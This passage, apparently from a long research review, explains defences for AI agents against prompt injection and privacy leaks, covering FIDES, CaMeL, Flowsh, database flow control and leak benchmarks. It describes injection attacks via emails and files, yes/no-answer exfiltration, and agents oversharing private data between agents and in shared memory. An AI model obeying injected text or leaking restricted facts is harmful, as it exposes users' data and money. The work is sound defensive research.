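4. If the answer is yes, the planner has the isolated model extract the details in the calendar tool's format. They go into a third variable, which the planner doesn't inspect.
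5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the third variable. The policy check allows the call if its rule accepts a decision based on an untrusted yes-or-no answer.

Technically, step 5 breaks the trusted-action policy, since an untrusted email influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues accept this because a single yes or no is unlikely to hijack the planner. An attacker who wrote one of the emails could still make a false meeting appear and choose its time and guests, but an instruction to forward Alex's mail would never reach a model that has tools. A stricter policy could also require the meeting details to be trusted, but it would block the legitimate invitation too.

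### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, sets the whole plan before the agent reads any data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. The planner receives only this request and translates it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, uses an isolated model to extract an address, and sends the reminder there. A custom interpreter runs these steps, and the email's contents cannot add more.

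The email can still corrupt a value. If it contains an attacker's address, the isolated model may return that address, and the reminder goes to the attacker. DeepMind's researchers pointed out this flaw in Willison's original pattern. In CaMeL, the interpreter tags each value with a capability, which records where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's supposed address came from an email, so it fails a policy that requires a trusted recipient. The program can then ask the user.

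The fixed plan and the labels stop different attacks. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking suite. In 97 of them, the attack needs a step that a program written for the user's task would never include, so the fixed plan generally defeats it without any labels. In the other 47, the planned steps could be enough for the attack. For instance, if the task already includes a payment, the attacker may only need to change the payee.

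A fixed plan is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. CaMeL's programs can contain branches, but the planner has to foresee them. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL that operates a computer needed plans averaging 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. A very general plan can also give control back to the attacker. When CaMeL was given the task of reading a file and following its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop that could run any tool named in the file. Garby and colleagues saw attacks succeed this way when the policy checks were off.

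| | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| When it plans | One step at a time | Before reading any data |
| How data can change the next step | The planner inspects a variable | The program takes a branch written in advance |
| What the policy check compares | Labels in a fixed order | Capabilities, under a policy written for each tool |
| Formal guarantee | Explicit secrecy for its agent loop | None comparable |

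Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can express restrictions that comparing labels can't. However, its security depends on each hand-written policy being correct and complete. CaMeL also has a privacy advantage because the company that provides the planning model never sees the user's emails, which a smaller model on the user's own computer could read instead.

### The cost in completed tasks

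Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Variables therefore prevent most of these injections even without the checks, but the FIDES planner can still inspect a malicious email and obey it. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either planner.

This zero leaves out three attacks that the benchmark counted as successes against FIDES but the researchers rejected after reading the runs. They excluded calls that the check had stopped, actions that the policy permits, and attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, such as one that made the agent recommend a particular destination. A user might well regard that last kind as a real attack. The labels were also unusually favourable, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any attack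 in the benchmark used, whereas a company does not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them. The table shows percentages for GPT-4o and for o1, an early reasoning model:

| Suite | GPT-4o, basic, no checks | GPT-4o, basic, checks | GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | o1, basic, no checks | o1, basic, checks | o1, FIDES, checks |
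|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Performance falls most in banking and chat because, in over 40 per cent of their tasks, the right steps depend on data the agent finds along the way. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action policy forbids. The travel policies allow many tools even in an untrusted context, so the basic planner's performance falls only slightly. FIDES did worse in travel because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables; o1 did so less often.

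*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that such comparisons are unfair to the checks. Many real agents ask a person before every consequential action, but the figures for the undefended planner don't count those requests. With the o3-mini model, a basic agent that had to ask for approval completed only 24.3 per cent of tasks without making a request. FIDES completed 50.1 per cent, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to plan around them, completed 59.1 per cent. The argument is good where people do approve each action, but weaker for an agent that would otherwise run without asking anyone.

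Tests of CaMeL on newer models show a similar drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking suite with GPT-5.2, where it completed 67 per cent of ordinary runs without its policies and 37.5 per cent with them. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL to all of AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 but let some attacks through. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, most of the loss came from protecting each agent individually, and tracking data between agents generally added less.

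#### Checking commands whose effects are unknown

These designs depend on a program being able to tell from a request what a tool will do. That is possible for sending an email but not for a shell command, which may start other programs and change files not named in the command. *Flowsh* therefore runs the command first and holds back its effects. It keeps file changes in a temporary layer until the policy check has passed or the user has approved them. It checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can recall data once a server has received it.

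In November 2026, *Flowsh* reported tests with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks, each run three times. They compared it with sandboxes, which restrict what a command can reach but don't track where data came from:

| | Tasks completed with approvals | Requests per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
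| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| *Flowsh* | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

The attack figures show how much damage a hijacked agent could do, not how easily GPT-6.2 Sol can be fooled, because in the test the attacker could dictate the model's output as soon as malicious text reached the model.

Almost all of the loss came from tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, where a call is most likely to fail both policies at once. Without approvals, the agent completed only 6 of 27 runs of these tasks. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data.

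### Exceptions to the policies

Tasks of that kind often need an exception, in which someone endorses untrusted data or declassifies restricted data. The policy check can enforce these decisions but can't assess whether they are wise.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes an email that lists ten jobs, each of which needs a consequential tool call. If the user endorses the email, Prudentia can do all ten jobs without asking again, but the endorsement also covers any job an attacker has added to the list. Prudentia has no equivalent for declassification. The user has to approve each disclosure separately, because Prudentia's designers thought that whether to disclose something depends too much on the situation.

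*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to one exact call. The approval doesn't change any label, and it expires once the program has made that call. If Alex allowed his agent to send Priya's figures to the accountant, the agent would need a new approval to send them to Marco.

Garby and colleagues measured the benefit and the risk of endorsement in their own agent. With one model, the agent completed 36 of 48 ordinary banking runs when it could endorse data and 30 when it couldn't. But the only two attacks that succeeded against the agent relied on endorsement. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the false bill and paid it. Without endorsement, the program blocked the payment, but it would also have blocked payment of a genuine bill.

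#### Counting the bits

A typed answer can also serve as an exception that no person reviews. Suppose a policy lets any yes-or-no answer about a confidential document go to outsiders, on the grounds that it carries only one bit. The document contains a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values. Each well-chosen question, such as "Is the code above 4999?", halves the number of values that remain. Since

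2¹³ = 8,192 < 10,000 < 16,384 = 2¹⁴,

thirteen answers aren't always enough, but fourteen always are. The program would have to limit the total number of bits that leave the document, because each answer looks harmless on its own.

The same calculation applies to untrusted data. If the planner gets answers to fourteen yes-or-no questions about an attacker's email, those answers can select any one of 16,384 outcomes. Garby and colleagues add that, in a given run, an auditor can't tell a harmless typed answer from a real leak. Costa and colleagues' tests didn't use this exception, so the AgentDojo results don't measure how safe it is.

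#### False answers of the right type

A fixed type limits the form of an answer but doesn't make it true. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that reads a public issue through a temporary copy of itself. The copy may return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name. An attacker can't pass an instruction through these fields but can make a serious fault look minor. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore keep the answer labelled as untrusted unless whoever deploys the system has explicitly decided otherwise.

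False content can pass through a permitted flow even more easily. Alex is allowed to read a public web page that gives the wrong sales figure, and both policies let the agent include that figure in his summary.

#### Tired approvers

A person decides the remaining exceptions. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Flowsh*, users of the coding agent Claude Code approve about 93 per cent of its permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it makes a rare dangerous request easier to miss. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

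Fewer approval requests should help. In 39 of 45 attack runs, the first request from *Flowsh* concerned the attack, so the user wouldn't have clicked through harmless ones first. But the test used an ideal approver who rejected every attack. Nobody has yet shown that real users make better decisions when a request includes the data's source.

### Microsoft's products

Microsoft added features based on these ideas to two products in 2026, and both features are off by default. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, turning on the experimental setting `FIDES_IFC` makes the assistant apply built-in policies to selected GitHub tools and show a dialog when a tool call fails the policy check.

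The Microsoft Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents, comes closer to the full FIDES design. Its security module can hide untrusted results in variables, let the planner query an isolated model, and check every tool call. The developer chooses whether the module blocks a call that fails the check or asks a person to decide.

Someone also has to supply the policies. For tools that have none, Microsoft suggests using the hints in their MCP descriptions. The program could always allow a tool that only reads data and has no contact with outside entities. If a read-only tool has outside contact, the program could allow it only when all its arguments are public. A destructive tool might always need approval.

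Kravchenko and colleagues show that an agent can have working labels and still allow an attack that its policies don't cover. They built two configurations with the Agent Framework's FIDES features and tested them on 20 corporate tasks. Between 26 and 35 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the settings. The policies for these configurations didn't cover some of the tasks' requirements, such as an exact recipient or a step that may happen only once. No attack succeeded against their own system, APPA, whose policies did cover those requirements. Since they designed the tasks and wrote the policies for both systems, the test doesn't show that APPA is generally safer.

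### Flow policies inside the database

Labels on tool results are too coarse for some database work, where one answer may combine thousands of records. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu argue that the database itself should enforce policies on data flow, as databases already do for data validation and access control. They call this data flow control.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, illustrates the idea with an agent that prepares tax returns. The agent reads a table of receipts and adds deductions to a table of expenses. Only half the cost of a business meal is deductible under US law, but the agent tries to deduct more. An access rule can't prevent this, because the agent needs to read every receipt. A rule on the expenses table can't prevent it either, because only the receipts table shows which purchases were meals.

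A data flow policy names the source table, the destination table and a condition that links them:

`Receipts.cat != 'Meal' or Expenses.biz_use <= 50%`

If a new expense violates the condition, the database leaves it out and warns the agent. A second policy requires each expense to derive from the receipt with the same identification number. This prevents the agent from inventing an expense, even a plausible one. The policy compares only identification numbers, so catching a wrong amount would require another condition.

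Recording the full provenance of every result can make a query a hundred or more times slower. DAPLab avoids this by rewriting the agent's query so that the database checks the policy's condition as it runs the query. In one standard test, adding the policy increased a query's running time from 100 milliseconds to 100.11.

DAPLab also asked two leading models to judge whether queries broke the rule on meals. Neither was right more than half the time, and the better one rejected every query. The test was small, with only ten queries per setting, but the models also lacked the information they needed most, which was how each record in the result had been derived.

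Data flow control doesn't yet track data from one tool call to the next. If the agent first copies receipts into a temporary table and later moves them into expenses, the policy no longer applies. The database also can't track a figure that the agent puts in an email, so an agent that reads Priya's workbook from a database and then writes to Marco would still need labels on its context.

### Models that resist injection

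Newer models may resist prompt injection well enough to make these checks unnecessary. There is some evidence for this. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because its attacks no longer succeed against leading models, even without a defence. The 152 successful injections against GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how current models behave.

But resistance to familiar attacks doesn't carry over to every model or every attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports one test on AgentDojo's tasks in which 22.6 per cent of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded. On AgentThreatBench, a newer benchmark, Kravchenko and colleagues recorded success rates of 40 to 69 per cent against three 2026 models that had no effective protection. Those rates probably overstate the everyday risk, since the prompts encouraged the models to follow instructions embedded in data. *Optimizing Agent Planning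 for Security and Autonomy* cites a 2025 study in which attacks defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time, and twelve other defences about as easily.

Even a very low rate can be too high for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text. If one malicious message in a thousand succeeds, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a thousand messages has a chance of

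1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of succeeding at least once. If the worst result is a badly sorted inbox, the user may reasonably accept that risk instead of losing a third of the agent's unattended work. The same risk is much harder to accept for an agent that can make payments or read private code.

Better resistance to injection also doesn't help in Marco's case, where nobody injects anything. Such resistance weakens the argument for the trusted-action policy much more than the argument for permitted flow. A company that relies on its model to resist attacks therefore has more reason to apply permitted flow in every context, including the trusted ones that the either-or rule exempts.

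## What counts as a leak between agents, and how often it happens

A policy check compares a message's recipients with the people allowed to read it, so someone first has to decide who those people are. Knowing how sensitive the information is isn't enough to decide this. Sending a diagnosis to the patient's doctor isn't a leak, although the diagnosis is very sensitive. Even something as trivial as the date of an office move has leaked if the landlord learns it before the company has given notice.

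*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) describes the simplest case of a leak between agents. A user tells one agent something it is allowed to know, and to complete the task, that agent passes it to another agent that isn't allowed to know it. No one has attacked the system, and only the second disclosure is a leak. A filter that checks only how sensitive the information is would have to block both disclosures or neither.

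### Contextual integrity

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in a 2004 law review article, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. This test is more precise than permission alone. A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission, such as a promise of confidentiality. Changing any one of them can make an appropriate flow inappropriate.

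Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, give the example of an employee with a medical appointment. Suppose the employee is Priya, her appointment is from 10 to 11, and Marco wants to arrange a meeting with her:

| Parameter | Telling HR | Telling Marco everything | Telling Marco only the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Priya's agent | Priya's agent | Priya's agent |
| Recipient | HR | Marco | Marco |
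| Subject | Priya | Priya | Priya |
| Type of information | Medical appointment, 10 to 11 | Medical appointment, 10 to 11 | Busy, 10 to 11 |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, to record an absence | To find a time to meet | To find a time to meet |
| Appropriate? | Yes | No | Yes |

Reader sets work badly in this case. If only Priya and HR may read the calendar entry, the join gives the same reader set to any sentence derived from it, including "Priya is busy from 10 to 11". The policy check would then withhold the one fact Marco needs. He can receive it only if someone declassifies the shorter sentence or the calendar stores the time and the reason as separately labeled items.

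A reader set can also be too permissive. HR is allowed to know about the appointment, but an agent that helps HR choose whom to promote shouldn't take it into account. Studies of leaks between agents often measure either whether a person may know something or whether a task should use it, but not both, which is a major reason their rates differ so much.

### Boundaries and channels

Priya's appointment could cross each of the four kinds of boundary:

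| Boundary | How the appointment might cross it |
|---|---|
| Between agents | Priya's calendar agent mentions it to an agent that books rooms |
| Between users | An assistant that the whole team shares mentions it to Marco |
| Between sessions | The assistant saves it on Monday and recalls it on Thursday for another task |
| Between organisations | The assistant includes it in a request to an outside booking service |

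One message can cross several of these boundaries at once. A crossing is harmless if the recipient is allowed to have the information.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, list seven channels through which information can travel in a system of several agents. Their benchmark can record all seven, but they measured only three on a large scale:

| Channel | Share of runs or scenarios with a leak |
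|---|---|
| Final output to the user | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Arguments sent to tools | 62 to 86%, depending on the model, in a sample of 100 scenarios |
| Logs, including the model's reasoning | Higher than for tool arguments, in the same sample |
| Results returned by tools | Not measured at scale |
| Files and records the agents create | Not measured at scale |

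Logs leak more than tool calls because a model may include a private detail in its reasoning but leave it out of the call. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private details appeared in the logs in 85 per cent of the sampled scenarios and in tool arguments in 74 per cent. Whether a private detail in the logs matters depends on who can read them, and the readers may include outside contractors or the company that hosts the system.

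### Leaks that the final output doesn't show

El Yagoubi and colleagues became interested in these channels after an audit of real healthcare workflows found a leak that involved no attacker. A scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent when delegating part of the work of confirming an appointment. The confirmation itself contained nothing improper, so a reviewer who read only that would have approved the run.

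To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and typically 29 private fields, about three of which the task needs. Two experts in the relevant profession judged which fields were necessary. One agent coordinates and delegates to another. A single agent also attempts the same task alone. The five models tested all date from 2024, although the tests ran between October 2025 and January 2026.

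Leaks are hard to find in the transcripts because models tend to rephrase. An agent might write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of copying the diagnostic code. El Yagoubi and colleagues therefore searched for planted markers and known formats, and also used a language model to compare meanings. The language model detected 82 per cent of the leaks they found.

When two agents split the work, the final output leaked sensitive information in 27.2 per cent of runs, compared with 43.2 per cent for a single agent. The researchers caution that the difference may come from the way the prompts were structured. When they also counted leaks in messages between agents and in shared memory, 68.9 per cent of the two-agent runs had leaked something.

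Later work, including Ogundoyin and Ikram's, repeats two figures from this study. The first is that internal channels leak at 2.1 times the rate of final output. This is the average rate for messages and shared memory, 57.8 per cent, divided by the rate for final output, 27.2 per cent. Messages alone leak at 2.5 times the rate of final output.

The second figure is that audits of final output miss 41.7 per cent of violations. This understates the result, because 41.7 per cent is a share of all runs, including those that leaked nothing. In these runs, the final output was clean but an internal channel leaked. As a share of the runs that leaked at all, they come to

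41.7 / 68.9 ≈ 61%.

An auditor who checked only final outputs would therefore miss about three in five of the runs with a leak.

However, AgentLeak counts any unnecessary private field that one agent passes to another as a leak, even if both agents belong to the same system and no person ever reads the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this strict standard by pointing to privacy laws that require organisations to limit internal sharing to what is necessary. They also argue that each extra copy gives an attacker or a careless administrator another chance to expose the data. But they distinguish such oversharing from a breach, in which the data reaches someone unauthorised, and they don't claim to have measured breaches. The 68.8 per cent for messages is best read as the rate of oversharing between agents.

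All five models leaked more often through messages than through final output, but their rates differed greatly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through messages in 28.1 per cent of runs and through final output in 3.3 per cent. Mistral Large leaked through messages in 96.2 per cent of runs and through final output in 47.5 per cent.

Attacks made little difference in the main test, where messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of runs without an attack, 70.6 per cent with a weak attacker and 66.3 per cent with a strong one. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, the rate was 28 to 35 per cent. The attacks in the main test can't explain this gap, although El Yagoubi and colleagues say they do, because runs without attacks leaked about as often as the others. The choice of scenarios or software may explain it instead.

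Common defences reduced leaks in the final output much more than leaks in internal messages. In one set of scenarios without attacks, an output filter reduced leaks in the final output from 48 to 1 per cent but left internal leaks at 31 per cent, because it did not check internal messages. An instruction to protect privacy reduced leaks in the final output to 19 per cent, but internal leaks only to 29 per cent.

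Masking private fields in messages and memory as well worked much better. In a test on 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. But the masking program was given the experts' list of the fields each task needed, and a real system would have to work out that list itself.

The study also used only two agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that adding agents changes who receives private information much more than how often it appears.

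### Several users sharing one system

*PiSAs* (Privacy in Shared Agentic Systems), by Gupta and colleagues, comes closer to measuring leaks by recipient. In each scenario, a team of coworkers shares one system. One of them has to make a decision, such as whether a patient can leave hospital, whether a drone flight may go ahead, or who should take which software ticket. The others hold some of the facts. The paper includes 265 scenarios across nine kinds of task, and each has a correct answer that the system can reach without disclosing anything inappropriate.

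Each fact has two labels, which correspond to the two questions about HR. The first marks whether the task should use the fact, and the second lists who may know it. A system can therefore commit two kinds of violation: passing on a fact that should play no part in the decision, or revealing a fact, even a necessary one, to a colleague who isn't on the list.

The researchers compared three arrangements. A single agent can hold everyone's information. Alternatively, each user can have an agent that sees only that user's information, and the agents either communicate through a coordinator or pass the conversation directly to one another. Gupta and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with a strict instruction to share only what the task couldn't do without. The main results match a sample of 90 scenarios, each run three times. Averaged over the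 eight models, they are:

| | Single agent | Coordinator | Peer to peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts disclosed in at least one of three runs | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Inappropriate facts disclosed in an average run | 29.3% | 17.7% | 12.0% |
| Restricted facts exposed to the wrong user in at least one of three runs | 100%, by definition | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Necessary facts gathered | 96% | 70% | 57% |
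| Correct decisions | 72% | 49% | 53% |

Giving each user a separate agent reduced inappropriate disclosure, but the agents also found fewer of the facts they needed. Moving from a single agent to the peer-to-peer arrangement cut disclosure in an average run by 59 per cent and the share of necessary facts gathered by 41 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore comes from agents sharing less information of every kind. Disclosure also didn't fall in every case. With Kimi K2.5, it was 57.9 per cent in the coordinator arrangement, compared with 49.5 per cent for the single agent.

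Gupta and colleagues also report that between 79.6 and 100 per cent of runs failed, depending on the model and the arrangement. The rates are high partly because a run fails if it discloses one inappropriate fact, exposes one fact to the wrong user, or misses one necessary fact. With a single agent, every run fails, because the agent's context always contains something that one of its users is not allowed to see. In the other two arrangements, some runs failed only because they missed necessary facts. Even with the best combination, GPT-6 Astra working peer to peer, only about one run in five was both complete and free of violations.

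#### What the disclosure rates count

The system first gathers facts into a summary and then makes its decision from that summary. Gupta and colleagues look for inappropriate facts in the summary and in the messages between agents, so their rates for inappropriate disclosure don't cover the final answer that a person reads.

In their worked example, Maya has to schedule several meetings, one of which Eli must attend. Eli has an oncology infusion on Tuesday from 10 to 11, and a hearing condition makes one of the rooms unsuitable for him. The single agent copied both medical details into its summary, but in the schedule it sent to Maya, it mentioned only that some attendees weren't available and that the room wasn't suitable. The benchmark counts the summary as a disclosure, although Maya learned nothing about Eli's health.

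When there was a coordinator, Eli's own agent told the coordinator that he had a medical appointment and that the room had caused him "medical episodes". The explanation with Maya's schedule then mentioned a "documented health requirement", so part of the private information did reach someone who had no need for it.

Exposure to the wrong user is closer to a leak in the sense used here, although it also measures what reaches a user's agent, not what the user reads. The rate averages about 15 or 16 per cent in the two arrangements with separate agents, but varies widely between tasks. When Claude Fable 5.1 worked peer to peer, the rate was 54.7 per cent for assigning software tickets, 21.4 per cent for scheduling meetings and less than 5 per cent for each of the other seven tasks. Seven of the eight models had rates between 54 and 61 per cent on the ticket task in that arrangement, which suggests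 that the task itself, or the way it is labelled, affects this rate more than the choice of model does.

The labels are also stricter than the annotators' judgement. Three annotators reviewed about 600 facts and judged whether the task should use each one. Their majority agreed with the benchmark on 86.5 per cent of the facts. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, the majority accepted a fact that the benchmark forbids, so some recorded violations are disclosures that many colleagues would find acceptable.

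### Why relevant details leak most

The scenarios contain three kinds of inappropriate fact. Personal details, such as Eli's recent break-up, are unrelated to the task. Attached details come with a fact the task needs, as the infusion comes with Eli's absence on Tuesday. Distractors, such as a colleague's wish to avoid a room because of an argument there, seem relevant to the decision but shouldn't affect it.

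| Kind of inappropriate fact | Disclosed by GPT-5.6 Sol as a single agent | Disclosed on average, all models and arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Attached details | 35.7% | 35.9% |
| Distractors | 42.9% | 53.0% |

The models are therefore very good at leaving out gossip, but much worse at leaving out details that help explain a decision, perhaps because doing the job well normally includes giving reasons. A test that plants only irrelevant secrets in an agent's context would find almost no leaks from these models.

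Gupta and colleagues then tried to help the model handle the attached details in the ticket task. Without help, GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed 18.0 per cent of the inappropriate facts. With a note warning that the exact details were sensitive but that the resulting constraint might matter, it disclosed 16.5 per cent, barely fewer. When the scenario also provided a clean version of the fact, such as "unavailable from 10 to 11", the rate fell to 4.9 per cent without the warning and 5.9 per cent with it.

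Separating private information from the useful part seems to be harder than recognising that it is private. This fits an earlier study of PrivacyChecker, a privacy filter, cited by Ogundoyin and Ikram, in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98 per cent of the time but leaked it in roughly a third of interactions. Someone has to produce a version without the private part. This is easy with a calendar, which already stores the time of an appointment separately from the reason for it, and harder with an email that mentions both in one sentence.

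### Shared memory moves the problem

In the results so far, agents had no memory store and could learn a colleague's facts only by asking. Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with notes that only one agent could read, with a store that every agent could read and write, and with both. These are the results for the coordinator arrangement:

| Memory | Messages per run | Necessary facts gathered | Inappropriate facts disclosed | Restricted facts exposed to the wrong user |
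|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 58.9% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Private | 12.3 | 54.3% | 13.7% | 10.1% |
| Shared | 5.7 | 66.4% | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| Both | 6.1 | 65.5% | 11.8% | 36.5% |

With a shared store, agents look facts up instead of asking for them. They send fewer than half as many messages, find more of what they need and disclose slightly less material that is inappropriate to share. But exposure to the wrong user roughly triples, because as soon as one agent saves a fact there, every user's agent can access it. Anyone who monitored only the messages would miss this increase and conclude that privacy had improved.

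The agents were explicitly told to save only what the whole team was authorised to see, and to leave out anything doubtful. Exposure was higher with weaker instructions. In a smaller test of the peer-to-peer arrangement with both kinds of memory, it was 35.6 per cent under the strictest instruction and 50.0 per cent with no instruction.

The shared store in these tests had no access controls. Limiting each stored note to the correct readers could prevent many of these exposures, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test this. Their results therefore show what happens when a company relies on the model's judgement to decide what belongs in shared memory. Private notes avoided most of the extra exposure but lacked some necessary facts, probably because agents left them out when condensing what they had read.

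### What filters cost

If the model can't reliably separate private from useful information, another program might do it before the text is passed on. Gupta and colleagues tested two such filters with GPT-5.6 Sol. Privasis is a small model that rewrites text according to privacy instructions. PrivacyChecker applies contextual integrity directly. It lists the flows of information in an agent's context, describes each by Nissenbaum's five parameters, classifies each as appropriate or inappropriate, and removes or generalises the information in the inappropriate ones.

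The main comparison makes both look effective for a single agent:

| | Inappropriate facts disclosed | Necessary facts gathered |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, main test | 24.8% | 97.0% |
| Privasis | 5.9% | 74.6% |
| PrivacyChecker | 6.2% | 77.9% |
| No filter, separate test of 36 scenarios | 6.5% | 81.4% |

The last row casts doubt on this. In a separate test with the same model and the same strict instruction, the agent without a filter disclosed only 6.5 per cent. The results for the filters also appear to come from 36 scenarios, since their failure rates fit 108 runs. If the scenarios were the same, the filters barely reduced disclosure and still removed some necessary facts. The large improvement in the main comparison would then be mostly due to the choice of scenarios.

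Gupta and colleagues found that, with several agents, neither filter reduced exposure to the wrong user. Only PrivacyChecker reduced inappropriate disclosure, and the reduction was modest. With peer-to-peer agents, the system using Privasis gathered 26.6 per cent of the necessary facts, compared with 50.1 per cent in the separate test without a filter.

Better instructions only partly solved the problem. In one version of the test, the Privasis filter received a list of what to remove and what to rephrase in each scenario. The single agent then disclosed 2.1 per cent of the inappropriate facts, but it still gathered only 74.1 per cent of the necessary ones, because the filter deleted useful facts even with instructions on which ones to rephrase.

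The researchers also tested PrivacyAlign, a small model trained to respect privacy. As a single agent, it disclosed 76.2 per cent of the inappropriate facts. With a coordinator, it disclosed 1.3 per cent but gathered only 2.4 per cent of the necessary facts. Agents that tell each other almost nothing will score very well on any measure of leakage, so a leak rate means little unless it is reported with the share of work completed.

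### Negotiations and long memories

In *PiSAs*, a careful system can always succeed without compromising privacy. MAGPIE, a 2025 benchmark by Juneja and colleagues, puts the two goals in conflict. In its 200 scenarios, agents for three to seven users negotiate over something important, and the scenarios are designed so that withholding private information prevents an agreement. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite leakage of up to 56 per cent in these negotiations, even when agents were explicitly told not to disclose the information. This rate reflects pressure to reach an agreement as much as carelessness. A human negotiator might also reveal a client's deadline to save a deal, but would usually ask the client first.

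CIMemories, also from 2025, studies leaks between sessions. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave models a growing collection of facts about one user and tested whether the models revealed them in tasks where they didn't belong. According to Gupta and colleagues, the violation rate rises as the user's tasks accumulate, an effect their own tests can't detect because they clear the memory after each run. A low rate on a single task is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant will leak information over a year of daily use.

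A newer benchmark, AgentSocialBench (2026), shows how much a leak rate depends on the scenarios. In one of its categories, a coordinator collects information from several users' agents for a group task. Gupta and colleagues relabelled these scenarios to match their own and ran both benchmarks on the same system with Claude Sonnet 5:

| | AgentSocialBench, no privacy instruction | AgentSocialBench, with instruction | *PiSAs* ticket task, no privacy instruction | *PiSAs* ticket task, with instruction |
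|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts disclosed | 13% | Almost none | 88% | 11% |
| Restricted facts exposed to the wrong user | About 12% | About 12% | About half | About half |

On both benchmarks, the instruction sharply reduced disclosure of facts that shouldn't be used for the task, but it had almost no effect on how often facts reached the wrong user.

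## Checks placed at the boundary between agents

A privacy instruction leaves the decision to the model that writes the message. Developers can also put a check at the boundary, so that separate software examines each message before another agent or an outside tool receives it. Suppose Alex's agent drafts this reply for Marco's agent: "Sales rose by 4 per cent. The results come out on Friday." The first sentence leaks Priya's figure, while the second is common knowledge in the company. The decision to stop the first sentence could lie in four places:

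| Where the decision lies | What it takes into account | How the figure could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| The model that writes the message | Everything in its context | The model misjudges the case or never considers privacy |
| A filter that redacts sensitive text | The message | The filter doesn't recognise "4 per cent" as sensitive |
| A filter that also checks the recipient | The message, the recipient and a list of permissions | The filter doesn't recognise "4 per cent" as sensitive |
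| Code that intercepts every outgoing call | The message, the recipient and a store of registered records | Nobody registered Priya's email, or the final comparison goes wrong |

### The model's own judgement

Models usually recognise private information when asked about it. Stanford AI Lab describes PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark that questions a model about a situation and then has it act as an agent in the same situation. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet answered nearly all the questions correctly, but as agents they leaked information in 26 and 38 per cent of cases respectively.

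In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) investigated the reasons for this gap by repeating the test with a prompt that stressed discretion and having the model write out its reasoning before it acted. The gap remained. When the model leaked information, its reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and dealt only with finishing the task.

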